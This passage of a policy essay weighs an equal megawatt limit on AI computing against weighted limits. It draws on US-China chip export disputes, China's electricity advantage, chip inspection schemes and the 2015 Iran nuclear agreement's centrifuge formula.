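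Chinese officials often object to being denied chips, but mainly as a matter of trade. When the United States restricted remote access to its chips in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said such practices departed from a consensus between the two presidents and undermined market rules, and it threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Asked five days earlier about a Chinese university said to have bought H200s, another foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning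 national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). In these reports, the officials claim a right to normal trade but don't ask for equal computing under a limit.

American officials defend the inequality openly. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect America's lead. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, gave a narrower reason, which was that companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by renting computing in third countries. The Select Committee had earlier proposed holding China to a tenth of American computing, which is hard to reconcile with any limit meant to produce equality.

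Some supporters of the controls see them as bargaining power. They argue that China would have little reason to accept a limit if the United States let it catch up first. They would relax the controls as part of an agreement but not before it, which at least leaves equal computing possible. Others may see no need for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that international cooperation might be unnecessary if export controls and strong security around AI models preserved the American lead, since the United States could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law.

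If Washington wants an agreement, the terms have to be acceptable to Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that the Chinese government would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts. One reason it gives is that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow took less than nine months to sign their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing. That distrust makes Beijing unlikely to accept a treaty that locks in a disadvantage.

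### The case for equal megawatts

A single megawatt limit for every state is easy to explain. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) describes energy use as a direct and easily understood measure of AI activity, and notes that governments already approve and restrict energy projects. The paper recommends energy use as a basis for pricing AI services, but the same qualities would help in a treaty. An equal limit would also avoid disputes over how to set the weights in a weighted one.

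Meters also require less intrusive inspection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to govern computing directly, in which a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would make verifiable claims about what the chip does. States would first have to agree on a design without hidden weaknesses. They would then need cameras and resident observers in the factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and detailed tests of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of n is

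1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

or 63 percent for a batch of 1,000. Applied to Chinese chips, this system could put foreign observers inside the factories that make parts for Huawei, and SMIC's defect rates are not public. Studies of inspection methods can miss this cost. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess technical feasibility and leave out concerns about sovereignty. China might accept less computing in return for keeping inspectors away from its chips, but the trade would be fair only if it could also choose the alternative.

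A plain limit rewards efficient hardware. Suppose the 910C state improves its chips from 476 to 600 H100e per megawatt. Under a plain limit of 100 megawatts, its computing capacity rises by 26 percent. Under a limit of 100 weighted megawatts, its capacity stays at 120,000 H100e while its power use falls from 252 to 200 megawatts, so it gains only a lower electricity bill. The weighted limit therefore gives a state less reason to replace inefficient hardware. But a state that cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines has less opportunity to improve its chips and benefit from a plain limit.

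One could also argue that a state ahead in chips need not give up its lead. Its companies paid for the research, and an agreement to reduce a common danger doesn't have to redistribute what each party already had. The United States would be more likely to sign a limit that let it keep some advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss caps on total data-centre computing as a way to preserve a balance of power. Such a balance might not require equal shares, but it would be hard to maintain if one side's computing grew much faster under the same megawatt limit.

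### A state with plentiful power

If the United States may keep its lead in chips, China could claim the right to keep its lead in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has in total. If both countries devoted the same share of their electricity to AI, with 910Cs in China and Blackwells in the United States, the ratio of Chinese to American computing would be

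2.4 × 0.40 = 0.96

China's extra electricity would almost exactly offset its less efficient chips. An equal megawatt limit prevents China from compensating in this way, because it caps electricity, where China leads, but not chip quality, where the United States leads.

The United States might also give up less under the limit than it appears to, because American companies already struggle to get enough power. Yew and Wen cite an estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership. Supporters of equal megawatts can argue that inspectors can measure power more easily than chips. This is a good practical reason for the limit, but it doesn't explain why only one side should keep its advantage.

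At present China would lose little, because it is short of chips, not power. The loss would become serious if Huawei made enough chips to use the spare electricity, which could happen during a long agreement. Setting each quota as a share of national electricity generation would preserve China's advantage, but a state could then raise its quota by building power stations.

### The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement

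*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training with uranium enrichment because both depend on a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most reactor fuel or about 90 percent for weapons. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU) per year. Iran's newer centrifuges could produce several times as much as its oldest type, the IR-1, so counting centrifuges regardless of type would have been a poor way to limit enrichment.

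In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. *Annex I*, the list of nuclear commitments published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), limits both the number and the type of centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. It had to store its more advanced IR-2m centrifuges under inspection, and could test certain newer types only in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

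The annex set no limit in SWU. It allowed only one type of centrifuge for production, so limiting the number of machines was enough to limit output. Each IR-1 could produce roughly one SWU a year, so 5,060 of them could produce about 5,060.

But the annex did require an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three types of centrifuge. The parties would need those measurements for a confidential plan that Iran gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the agreement. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, quotes the plan at length. Under the plan, Iran would replace its IR-1s with IR-2ms or IR-4s in years 11 to 13, and the number allowed by the end of year 13 would depend on their measured output.

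| Output per machine, SWU per year | Machines allowed | Total output, SWU per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 4 | about 3,100 | about 12,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

Between 3.6 and 5 SWU, the number of machines allowed would fall as their performance improved, keeping total output about the same. Any IR-1s still running would also reduce the number of new machines allowed. This is much like a weighted megawatt limit, in which more productive hardware uses up more of the quota. Above 5 SWU the number would stop falling, and the institute warned that this gave Iran a reason to make its centrifuges spin faster. The plan also provided for adjustments every eight months if measured performance changed, but its wording leaves unclear whether these would have removed that incentive. Weights for AI chips would need to keep rising with performance, without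 a ceiling.

Public summaries of the plan differ. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* says Iran would replace its IR-1s with equivalent capacity in IR-6s and IR-8s. In the plan as quoted by the institute, production would come mainly from IR-2ms and IR-4s, and total output could grow to about 2.5 times that of the 5,060 IR-1s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* puts the increase at a factor of two. It estimates that Iran's "breakout time", the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, would fall from a year to six months or less. The institute's estimate for year 13 is four months.

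For AI, the approach of the first ten years would equalise computing by allowing every state the same number of chips of one type, such as the H100, and putting better chips, such as Blackwells, in storage. The later approach would mean testing each type of chip and adjusting the quotas accordingly. An equal megawatt limit does neither, because it restricts power without accounting for how much computing each chip produces from it.

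The comparison is weakest on fairness between rivals. Only Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges; the United States and China accepted none on theirs. The SWU formula equated one country's old and new machines and never had to balance two competitors. Iran agreed to one-sided limits in return for sanctions relief, so a state may accept unequal treatment if it gets enough in exchange. For China, that might be access to better chips. But both the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and the agreement attached to it rule out treating the agreement's terms as a precedent for other states.

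Enrichment is also easier to measure than AI. One number describes a centrifuge's output, while a chip's useful output depends on the number format and on whether the work needs arithmetic or memory bandwidth. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its purity, but they have no comparable test for how dangerous an AI model is. Negotiators could also judge a mix of centrifuges and uranium by breakout time, which they aimed to keep at 12 months or more in the agreement's first years, but governments have no agreed equivalent for AI.

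The formula was also less firm than it looks. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* says the plan consisted only of "voluntary commitments". It also says Iran's supreme leader called in 2015 for a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years, about 15 times the plan's total. The United States left the agreement in 2018, long before year 11, so inspectors never had to apply the formula.
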